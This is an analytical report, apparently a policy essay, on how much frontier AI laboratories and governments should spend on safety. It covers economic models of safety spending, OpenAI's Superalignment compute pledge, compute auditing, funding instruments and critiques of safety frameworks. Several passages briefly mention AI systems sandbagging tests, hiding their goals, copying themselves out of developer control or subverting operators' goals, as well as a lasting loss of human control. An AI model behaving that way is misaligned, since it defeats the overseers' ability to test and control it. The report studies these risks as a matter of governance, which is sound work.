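Jones sets δ, the risk if nobody spends anything, at 1%, and φ, the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, at one half. He chooses α so that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He assumes that companies will develop AI in any case and, in the main version of the model, that people care only about those already alive.

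At the best level of spending,

share spent / share consumed = elasticity × risk × value of life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the model measures the value of life in years of consumption. The illustration above has the same structure, since its best s equals b times the remaining expected loss. With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, which Jones treats as a likely minimum. His full calculations give much larger numbers:

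| Scenario | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main version, with a risk of 1% | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value future generations, counted as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

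These results, from a draft of January 2025, seem too high. By Jones's own figures for the main version, people would pay at most 60% of one year's income to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of income for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's income and removes only about two thirds of that risk. The cause appears to be a units error, because the draft expresses the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of the ten-year period as though it were a single year's.

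Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best spending is then 15.8% for a risk of 10%, 8.3% for a risk of 5%, and zero for a risk of 1%. If people also value future generations as in the last row of the table, a 1% risk justifies spending nearly 3%.

AI Impacts found medians of 5% and 10% in its last two surveys, though it asked about disempowerment as well as extinction and set no date. People who accept those medians can use Jones's model to argue for spending several percent of GDP, but those who put the risk near 1% can only do so if they give weight to future generations or believe that spending reduces the risk more than Jones assumes. When Jones issued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research, he repeated his conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most scenarios. Anyone who cites a percentage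 from that version should check how it counts the cost. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

A share of GDP also can't serve as a target for a company. One percent of US GDP is around $290 billion a year, about 23 times Anthropic's total spending in 2025. Spending on that scale would have to cover far more than laboratory research, for example defences against engineered pandemics.

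### How Gan divides a laboratory's compute

Gan's model produces a figure that a laboratory could adopt. The laboratory in the model initially allocates 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the 18 months between when AI can do all software engineering and when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control. Part of the risk accumulates over time, because each month gives a capable AI system more opportunities to act against its developers. The rest comes from training stronger systems, which is dangerous however slowly the laboratory does it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks in every later month. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the laboratory keeps its original division of compute.

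A regulator can change the division within two limits. Customers may lose at most about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. No stage of progress may be delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the laboratory.

The 14.8% follows directly from the limit on lost services. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute that customers get. If they may lose 11.5% of that value, their compute can fall to

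45% × (1 − 0.115)² ≈ 35%.

With capability research still at 50%, about 15% remains for safety (14.8% by Gan's more exact calculation). This is therefore the largest constant share that the chosen limit allows. A regulator who let customers lose 34.5% of their services could allocate about 31% to safety, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 41%.

More compute brings diminishing returns. The speed at which the laboratory learns about safety, compared with its speed at the start, is

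1/2 + 1/2 × √(safety share / 5%).

The first half stands for learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what a company discovers by studying the models it has already released. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 14.8% by about 36%. That is still enough to lower the probability of catastrophe considerably, and the laboratory can lower it further by doing more of the safety research early:

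| Rule, with customers giving up the compute | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change of share | 26% for the first 30% of the capability gains, then 5% | 52% |
| Up to 12 different shares | Over a third at first, down to 5% by halfway | 51% |

Knowledge that arrives early reduces the danger in all the months that follow. Customers also lose much less when a given share of compute goes to safety at the start rather than at the end, because the laboratory's stock of chips doubles every six months and its models keep improving. The rule that changes the share only once would be far easier to write into law than the one with twelve shares, and it achieves nearly as much.

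Gan also ran the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and spending early then reduced it to 14%.

Gan acknowledges that all these probabilities rest on assumed hazards. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which presented it "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain. In the same example, the probability fell to around 40% if companies had to keep their assessed risk below a limit. Gan treats that reduction as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, which makes safety research quite productive in the model. If it were only a quarter as productive, the probability would be 98% at full speed and still about 97% with a constant safety share of 14.5%. The model is more useful for comparing ways to divide compute than for predicting their results.

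The case for spending early also depends on the main scenario's assumption that better models don't speed up safety research at all, even though they make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute by the end of the 18 months. The AI Futures Project expects time to be worth more late in the process, because smarter AI systems can help with safety work. Under Gan's equations, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should keep falling unless safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period, so the advice might change if better models helped safety research as much as capability research.

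### Who should give up the compute

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers immediately reduces the services they get but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research slows the arrival of better models, which gives safety research more time before each dangerous step. At a safety share of 14.8%, compute from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than the same amount from customers. But it also makes customers wait longer for the finished system, since each percentage point taken delays the end of the period by about three days.

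The harm from that delay depends on whether the laboratory's capability research chips can serve customers afterwards. If they can do so as soon as the work is finished, the customer share of all compute will jump from 35% to 95%. Each day of delay then does a lot of harm, so customers should give up the compute. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customer share only returns to 45%. Delay does little harm in that case, so capability research should give up some compute too. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after the work is finished.

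Anthropic's stock-market filing supports both possibilities. Gan notes that the company describes its compute as a single pool that it can move between uses, which suggests that it could switch the chips to serving customers. But the company also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased equipment poorly suited to them.

The size of the research programme also matters. A laboratory that devotes most of its compute to capability research can move a percentage point to safety with little delay. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it should contribute some of that compute to safety regardless of what happens to the chips afterwards. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the company should take extra safety compute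 from capability research. The 73% also includes free users, internal use and existing safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

A large safety share would also have to come partly from capability research. The more compute customers lose, the more each further unit matters to them. Once they have lost about 30% of the value of their services, taking compute from capability research is the smaller sacrifice in Gan's main scenario, under either assumption about the chips. For safety to reach one third of research compute while capability research stays at 50% of the total, it would need 25% of all compute. Customers' share would then fall from 45% to 25%, and they would lose about a quarter of the value of their services, which is not far below the 30% threshold.

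The answer can reverse depending on how quickly extra compute becomes less useful to customers. If its usefulness drops quickly, more of the compute should come from capability research. If it drops more slowly than Gan assumes, customers should give up compute even when the chips can't serve them later.

### Whether more money would produce more safety

A safety share measures spending on research, which may not produce the knowledge a company needs. Bengio and colleagues admit that some problems may require breakthroughs, which funding can't guarantee. Casper and Mindermann found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so a company could spend a third of its budget on research and still have accidents because it doesn't apply the results. Gan avoids the problem by measuring safety knowledge directly, by how much it reduces the danger, but no laboratory has a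 way to do this.

The field may also be unable to use so much money quickly. If Anthropic bought no more compute, it would have to multiply its safety compute by about 5.6 to give safety one third of its research compute. There is little direct evidence on how fast safety research can grow without losing quality, but OpenAI's safety workweeks rose 77% between January and September 2026. At that pace, a 5.6-fold increase would take about two years. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how useful the additional work was, and a company can increase hours quickly by moving people from other teams, which is harder to repeat every year.

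The AI Futures Project notes that some safety work needs a lot of compute, for example to improve the monitoring of AI systems while they run. But compute is easier to use up than researchers' time, so a laboratory that had to reach a high compute share by a certain date could be tempted to run more monitoring and call it research. The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits. Many outside researchers probably have better ideas than the ones they have enough compute to test, so donations would increase the number of people able to use the compute well.

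The limits on growth weaken Gan's result about early spending. In the model, a laboratory can raise its safety share from 5% to over a third on the first day without hiring or training anyone. If building that capacity takes about two years and the dangerous period lasts 18 months, most of the growth has to happen before the period begins. This is a good reason to start with a modest share now. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out minimum shares of 5–20% of compute immediately, partly because regulators and companies need to learn how to run such a scheme.

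Some safety research also speeds up capability research. Gan and the AI Futures Project consider a case in which a fifth of safety compute works as if it were capability compute. The damage depends on how much of the remaining compute the laboratory gives to capabilities. In Gan's main scenario, a safety share of 14.5% adds the equivalent of 2.9 percentage points to a capability share of 50%, and this spillover raises the probability of catastrophe by less than one point. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a safety share of 25% adds the equivalent of 5 points to a capability share of 5%, which doubles the effective effort on capabilities.

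The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish most of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might respond by keeping their best algorithms out of safety experiments, and researchers would then learn less about the most dangerous systems.

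## Turning a funding target into money spent

A company that adopts a safety share still has to provide the compute, and outsiders need some way to check that it did. OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 is the best-documented attempt. According to press reports, the team that the pledge was meant to support got far less compute than it expected, but nobody outside the company can show that OpenAI broke the pledge.

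### What OpenAI promised and what the team got

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They were starting a team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Over those four years, OpenAI would give this problem 20% of the compute it had secured by the time of the announcement. The plan needed a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale. The team also wanted to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them.

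OpenAI did not promise the whole 20% to the new team. It called the team its main bet but expected many others to contribute. It did, however, present the new effort as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on about six unnamed sources, that the team never received close to that share. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

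Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win an argument over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported at the time that the team's work would become part of the company's broader research.

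Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, which supports the sources' claim that there was a shortage but not their account of its size. The sources also may not have known how much compute other teams were using on the same problem.

Two months later, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking towards its 20% pledge and, if it was taking none, what percentage it gave to safety research. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day,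 Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute safety research had received.

Both versions are looser than the original. They widen the purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, so the work on ChatGPT that OpenAI had kept separate in 2023 could now count. They also replace the four years with "multiple years". OpenAI's later figure on the growth of safety workweeks doesn't show whether it met the pledge, because the figure measures people's time and the pledge was about compute.

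### Why the wording mattered

Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. A South China Morning Post headline said the mission would use a fifth of the company's compute, and even Kahn's headline leaves out the words "to date". One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% a year at first with most of it coming at the end.

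To see how much these readings differ, suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled it every year, reaching 200, 400 and 800 units over the next three years. The table shows the share of each year's compute that would go to the pledge.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
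| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The headline reading of the target requires 15 times as much compute as 5 units a year. The assumption that compute doubles every year may also be too cautious. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. If OpenAI's stock of compute had grown that fast, 5 units would be less than 0.1% of it by the fourth year.

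The four years end in July 2027. Even if OpenAI had given the problem no compute for three years, it could still deliver the full 20 units in the fourth by setting aside 2.5% of that year's compute, so nobody can prove a breach before the deadline. Waiting would also save money, since compute tends to get cheaper. But compute delivered in 2027 would come too late for a team that disbanded in 2024.

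Altman's broader version is even easier to satisfy. Anthropic's safety work appears to take about 4% of all its compute. If OpenAI's took a similar share, it would already use about three times the 1.3% that the pledge requires on the weaker readings, and OpenAI could keep the pledge without adding any safety research.

A better pledge would leave less to interpret by specifying the total that the share is measured against, the period and the kind of work that counts, and it would give someone the job of checking. For example, a company could promise that at least 10% of the chip-hours it uses for research each calendar year will go to work on catastrophic risk, and that an outside auditor will publish the result by the following March.

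### Auditing a shared pool of compute

Checking would be fairly easy if a laboratory kept its safety chips in a separate building. But companies such as Anthropic move chips between uses all the time. An auditor would therefore have to reconstruct the split from records, in roughly these steps:

1. Establish the total from cloud invoices, chip leases and the electricity use of the company's own data centres.
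2. Convert different chips into a common unit. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Tom's Hardware notes, and an hour on one kind is not worth an hour on another. Rental prices would do as a conversion rate, if the auditor fixes them before the year begins.
3. Compare the total with the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. A large gap means that some work is missing from the logs.
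4. Draw a random sample of the jobs that the company labelled as safety research, read the plans and results, and classify them again. The auditor should do the same with a sample of other jobs, in case the company missed some safety work.
5. Compare what safety teams requested with what they received, and note who turned them down and why.

The auditor can carry out the fourth step without checking every job. Suppose a company reports a safety share of 10%. The auditor samples 400 safety jobs, giving larger jobs a proportionally larger chance of selection, and finds that 60 of them, or 15%, were capability research. The corrected share is 8.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points. Sampling won't settle disagreements about what counts as safety, so the auditor also needs written rules for mixed cases.

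Electronic monitoring can help to verify some uses of computing power, but it can't show whether the work is safety research or capability research. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that monitoring chips could help to verify rules about large training runs. But safety and capability research can use the same chips in much the same way. For example, one team may train a model to hide its goals so that colleagues can practise detecting this, while another trains a model to write better code.

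Counting running costs as research can also inflate a company's reported safety share. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its riskiest internal work. It adds about 20% to the compute used, but only for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023. If a company monitored all its research this way and counted the monitoring as safety research, it would report a safety share of 20/120, or about 17%, without running any safety experiments. Monitoring may well prevent more harm than an average research project, so companies should report it, but on a separate line.

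Outside assessors have recently gained more access to these companies, though not to examine budgets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models from within, studying alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors can get access to things like source code, training data and unfinished models. A spending auditor would instead need invoices, job logs and budget requests.

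The terms Apollo accepted would also make such an audit harder to publish. In an announcement quoted by thezvi, Apollo says it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Almost everything known about the Superalignment team's compute comes from conversations with people who worked on the team or knew its work. Without OpenAI's confirmation, an auditor who heard the same story could publish it only after finding the refused requests in the company's records, though the auditor could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm it.

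### Other ways to get the money spent

A pledge is only one way to fund safety research. Governments could make a minimum safety share a condition of a licence or contract, or tax computing power and spend the proceeds on it. They could also lower the cost of the research with tax credits or grants, or pay for results. These options differ mainly in what officials have to observe and how companies can get around them.

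| Instrument | What an official has to observe | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Whatever the company publishes | Word it vaguely, or restate it later in looser terms |
| Licence condition | The safety share of the company's whole budget or compute | Relabel capability work, or move it to an affiliate or another country |
| Procurement condition | The same, but only for government suppliers | Relabel work, or give up the contract |
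| Levy on chips or compute | How much computing power the company buys or uses | Buy or rent it abroad |
| Tax credit | How much the company spends on safety beyond what it would have spent anyway | Relabel existing work |
| Matched public grants | Payments to independent researchers | Claim matching money for gifts already planned, or overvalue donated cloud time |
| Prize | Whether an entry passes a published test | Tune the entry to the test |
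| Advance market commitment | Whether a product meets a specification | Meet the specification but not its purpose |

In theory, a licence condition has the strongest effect, because a company that fails to comply can't operate. But it requires the full audit described above every year, and the companies being audited have good lawyers and a reason to classify work generously as safety research. A condition in government contracts needs the same audit and has less force. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, so turning down such a contract would cost a company of that size less than moving a tenth of its research compute.

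A levy avoids the question of what counts as safety research inside the company, because the tax office only needs to know how much computing power the company buys. Gan notes that Jones raises the possibility of a tax on GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, to pay for safety research. Even a 1% levy on Anthropic's five largest compute deals would raise around $1 billion a year, or 100 times the annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. This figure is based on Tom's Hardware's estimate that the deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything.

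A levy moves the problem of defining safety research from the company to a grant-making agency, which must spend the money well. The agency has less reason to cheat, but it may lack expertise. A levy does little for research that only company staff can do, such as experiments on unreleased models, unless the law opens those models to outsiders. It also encourages companies to build their next data centre in a country without the tax.

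With a tax credit, the company chooses the projects, so it can use its own models and knowledge, but it also gains from relabelling existing research as safety work. If a laboratory with $4 billion of capability research reclassified 5% of it, a 20% credit would pay the laboratory $40 million for research it was already doing. Many countries already give tax relief for research of any kind, so a safety credit also has to be more generous than the general one to make a difference. Paying only for increases over an earlier year would reduce the waste, but it would also reward companies that started with very little.

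With matched grants, a government adds a dollar for each dollar that a company gives to independent researchers. These grants are easier to check, because the money leaves the company and the recipient can confirm that it arrived. Contributions of cloud time are harder to value, since a company might count them at full list price even when the chips would otherwise have been idle.

Prizes and advance market commitments pay for results, so nobody has to audit the spending. In an advance market commitment, buyers promise to purchase a product at a set price if someone develops it. In 2009, donors used a $1.5 billion commitment to get pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The method suits safety products that a buyer can specify, such as hardware that proves what a set of chips has been doing, but it works poorly for open research questions. For example, nobody can yet write the test that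 a method for controlling superintelligent AI would have to pass.

The choice of test matters just as much for a prize. Scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark, for example, mostly follow general capability, so a prize for the best score would probably go to whoever trained the biggest model. Winners also get the money only after they have paid for the work, which favours rich laboratories over universities.

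None of these instruments is enough on its own. Grants financed by a levy are the easiest to verify and would help independent researchers most. For work inside the laboratories, a government would do better to start by requiring companies to report their safety share under common rules, because it can't enforce a minimum share while nobody knows how to measure it.

The main laws on frontier AI (the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) do not set a minimum safety share. Neither does the White House Accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. The closest provision is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including money and compute, but the code doesn't specify how much is appropriate. A less prominent law or an unpublished government contract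 might contain a number.

### What governments spend

Governments can also pay for safety research themselves. Most public figures are sums governments announced when they launched a programme, so they show the rough scale of spending but may differ from late-2026 budgets.

| Government | Safety | AI capability and computing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (2023) | Up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh (2025) |
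| United States | $10 million a year for the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2024) | Up to $800 million in defence contracts with four AI companies (2025) |
| European Union | No separate figure for the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission | €20 billion planned for very large AI data centres, including private money (2025) |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute (2024) | C$2 billion over five years for AI computing (2024) |
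| Singapore | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre (2022), which became its AI safety institute in 2024 | More than S$1 billion over five years (2024) |
| China | No comparable public figure | A national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (2025) |

For every dollar Canada set aside for AI computing, it gave its safety institute 2.5 cents. This is the cleanest comparison because both sums come from the same budget and cover the same five years. Singapore's ratio appears to be at most five cents per dollar, but its two sums cover periods that start in different years.

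The other rows are rougher. A supercomputer serves climate scientists and drug researchers as well as AI developers, some of whom may use it for safety research. The American contract figures are upper limits on purchases rather than research grants. The safety column also omits a good deal, such as university research on robustness that a national science agency funds under another name.

To meet the one-third target of Bengio and colleagues, Canada would have needed to allocate C$1 billion to safety alongside the C$2 billion for computing. That C$1 billion is 20 times what its safety institute received. Counting safety work elsewhere in the budget could not plausibly close the gap.

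A safety institute doesn't need as much money as a laboratory to be useful, since it mostly tests models that others have paid to train. But it has to hire from the same small group of researchers, and laboratories can pay them far more. If the institute paid each researcher $500,000, as the invented laboratory in an earlier example did, a budget of $10 million would cover only 20 of them.

### Grants to outside researchers

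Companies and philanthropists also pay for research at universities and nonprofits. These are some of the larger programmes with a published sum:

- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started an AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in October 2023, with more than $10 million.
- OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for superalignment research in December 2023, together with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.
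- Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025.
- The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities.

These sums are small beside what the laboratories spend internally. The rough estimate of $360 million for Anthropic's safety compute in the first half of 2026 is nine times Open Philanthropy's offer. Outside research is therefore very sensitive to the decisions of a few companies, and a company could double the money available to independent researchers with a small part of its budget.

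Outside researchers can publish results that embarrass a developer, but they depend on donors for money and often on the same developers for access to models. Company grants are therefore most useful when someone outside the company picks the recipients, as in the Alignment Project, where a government institute runs the competition.

The largest philanthropic promise has the same problem as the 2023 pledge. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. It did not say how it would divide the money between them or how many years it would take to spend it. One percent of that sum would be $250 million, more than the four grant programmes above combined, but the wording would allow the foundation to spend less than that on AI safety.

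## Testing whether a safety protocol looks backward

Safety research protects people only if companies apply the results, and the rules for doing so are mostly in their safety frameworks. Critics say that these frameworks look backward: they guard against dangers that somebody has already described, while the next model may bring new ones. Four questions help to check whether this is true of a particular protocol:

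1. Does testing start only once the model exists, or even after staff have begun to use it?
2. Do the thresholds cover only harms that people already know about?
3. Does someone have to show harm before anyone acts?
4. Is there a plan for when prevention fails?

### How a safety framework runs

Most frameworks follow roughly the same five steps:

1. The company names a danger, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen with a model's help.
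2. It sets a capability threshold. Google DeepMind does this by working out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the smallest set of abilities the model would need.
3. It tests the model. Because a model may improve before the next test, DeepMind also sets a lower alert level, which should give a warning before the model reaches the threshold.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against thieves.
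5. Senior staff decide whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, describes how Anthropic's first framework applied these steps in 2023. The company sorted models into levels loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. A chess program was level 1. The chatbots of the time were level 2, because they showed early signs of danger but gave unreliable information about topics such as biological weapons. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of such weapons or showed a limited ability to act on their own. Anthropic left the details of level 4 and above for later. It promised to test again each time the compute used for training grew fourfold.

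Other dangerous industries set limits on risk itself. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours, and British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that AI companies use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk. Abilities are easier to measure, but measuring them leaves out who has access to the model and how well defended the possible victims are.

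### Does testing start too late?

A test just before public release comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique of five companies' frameworks by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. They found that Anthropic had standards for deploying models and protecting them from theft, but none for training them. Google DeepMind treated automated AI research as a form of misuse, as though the main danger came from outsiders who got hold of a model. Collman and colleagues think the developer's own use is more dangerous, and neither customer filters nor security against theft would reduce that danger.

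Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has access. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

Some frameworks require tests before training ends. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. DeepMind promised to assess the likelihood of dangerous abilities before and during training. Collman and colleagues credit DeepMind for this but object that nobody knows how often a company has to test. A model might gain a dangerous ability after its effective compute has grown by only half.

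Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, so a defender of current practice can say that earlier tests would be guesswork. Collman and colleagues themselves write that any prediction of a model's properties is "always a guess". But a company can allow for what it doesn't know. If dangerous abilities doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizons, and a company tested every three months, they could grow between tests by a factor of

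2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8.

The alert would then have to go off at just over half the threshold. Dangerous abilities may well grow faster or slower than this, which is a reason for a wider margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

A company can therefore reasonably reject demands for accurate forecasts on the grounds that forecasting is guesswork. But this does not justify leaving a new model unprotected until the test results arrive, because the company can start with strict precautions and relax them later.

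### Do the thresholds cover only known harms?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wrote thresholds for biological weapons before any AI-assisted pandemic had happened, so their safety protocols don't literally look backward. In February 2025, DeepMind also included thresholds for models that might be able to undermine human control. The better criticism is that companies plan only for harms they can describe. DeepMind wrote of "foreseeable paths" to harm, and OpenAI of scenarios it "could reasonably envision".

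Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield, which requires avoiding the mines you can detect, getting better at detecting them, and allowing for the ones you will miss. They found that most frameworks attempted to address known dangers, a few companies did some work on detecting others, and almost none allowed for dangers they would miss. Their best example is Anthropic's handling of persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it did not understand the ability well enough. It also promised, in the same framework, to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat.

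Other gaps concern combinations of events. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh objects that several models might be dangerous together even if each passes its tests alone, and that AI might contribute to a disaster indirectly, for example by making a war more likely. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Companies have no agreed response to such a situation.

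Records of past accidents can't fill these gaps. As Ziosi and colleagues note, most AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which are more likely to cover events that attract publicity, and no database can include a new kind of incident before it first happens. Even dangers that companies foresee can appear before their frameworks are ready. Anthropic listed an AI system's attempts to subvert its operators' goals as a future risk and, according to Collman and colleagues, published evidence of such behaviour in its own model a couple of months later.

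A company can't be expected to list dangers nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues instead want companies to estimate the total risk, including an allowance for unknown dangers, and to publish the number even if it is a guess, which would let others criticise the assumptions. But estimates of extinction risk can double when a survey changes its wording, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to choose a low number. The estimate would therefore be more useful for questioning the company than for deciding whether a model is safe. Precautions that work against many dangers, such as limiting which systems a model can reach, don't require a correct list of dangers or a correct risk estimate.

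### Does someone have to show harm first?

Under a safety framework, a company should act when a model has a dangerous ability, whether or not the model has hurt anyone. This is the best reply to the claim that frameworks look backward. For example, a promise to hold back any model that could help make a pathogen until certain safeguards are ready also applies to models the company hasn't built. Mengesha, who is otherwise critical, agrees that companies have made firm promises of this kind and named the bodies that will decide.

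Someone still has to show that the model has the ability, and a test can miss it. Testers may give the model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Test results therefore set only a lower limit on what the model can do, but Collman and colleagues accuse several companies of treating them as an upper limit.

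Suppose that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If one model in five is dangerous, the chance that a model is dangerous despite passing the test is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

As developers get closer to the threshold, perhaps half of all new models are dangerous. The chance is then

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

The test is as good as before, but passing it is much less reassuring.

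Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can also build up if a company accepts each new model because it adds little risk compared with its predecessor or a competitor's model. If ten models in a row are each 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point.

If-then promises also have exceptions, and companies can rewrite them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues noticed that it later removed this commitment, although it still promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Mengesha adds that Anthropic allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

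Kasirzadeh would go further. At the higher levels, she would require developers to show that a model is safe before they deploy it or build a bigger one, even if this slows them down considerably. The usual objection is that premature rules do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, fear that such rules would concentrate AI in a few hands. Mengesha notes that false alarms also damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to loosen it.

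This objection deserves more weight when the precaution costs more. If a precaution costs $10 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth taking once the loss is more than 1% likely. If it costs $500 million, the loss has to be more than 50% likely. Extra monitoring inside a company is therefore much easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban.

### Is there a plan for failure?

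Mengesha's main complaint is that companies write their frameworks as if prevention will work. Each company has decided what should trigger its own safeguards but doesn't know what other developers, cloud providers and governments would do in an emergency, so they would all have to discuss this for the first time during the crisis. Other fields prepare in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health emergencies within a set time, and nuclear authorities use a common scale so that everyone understands how serious an accident is.

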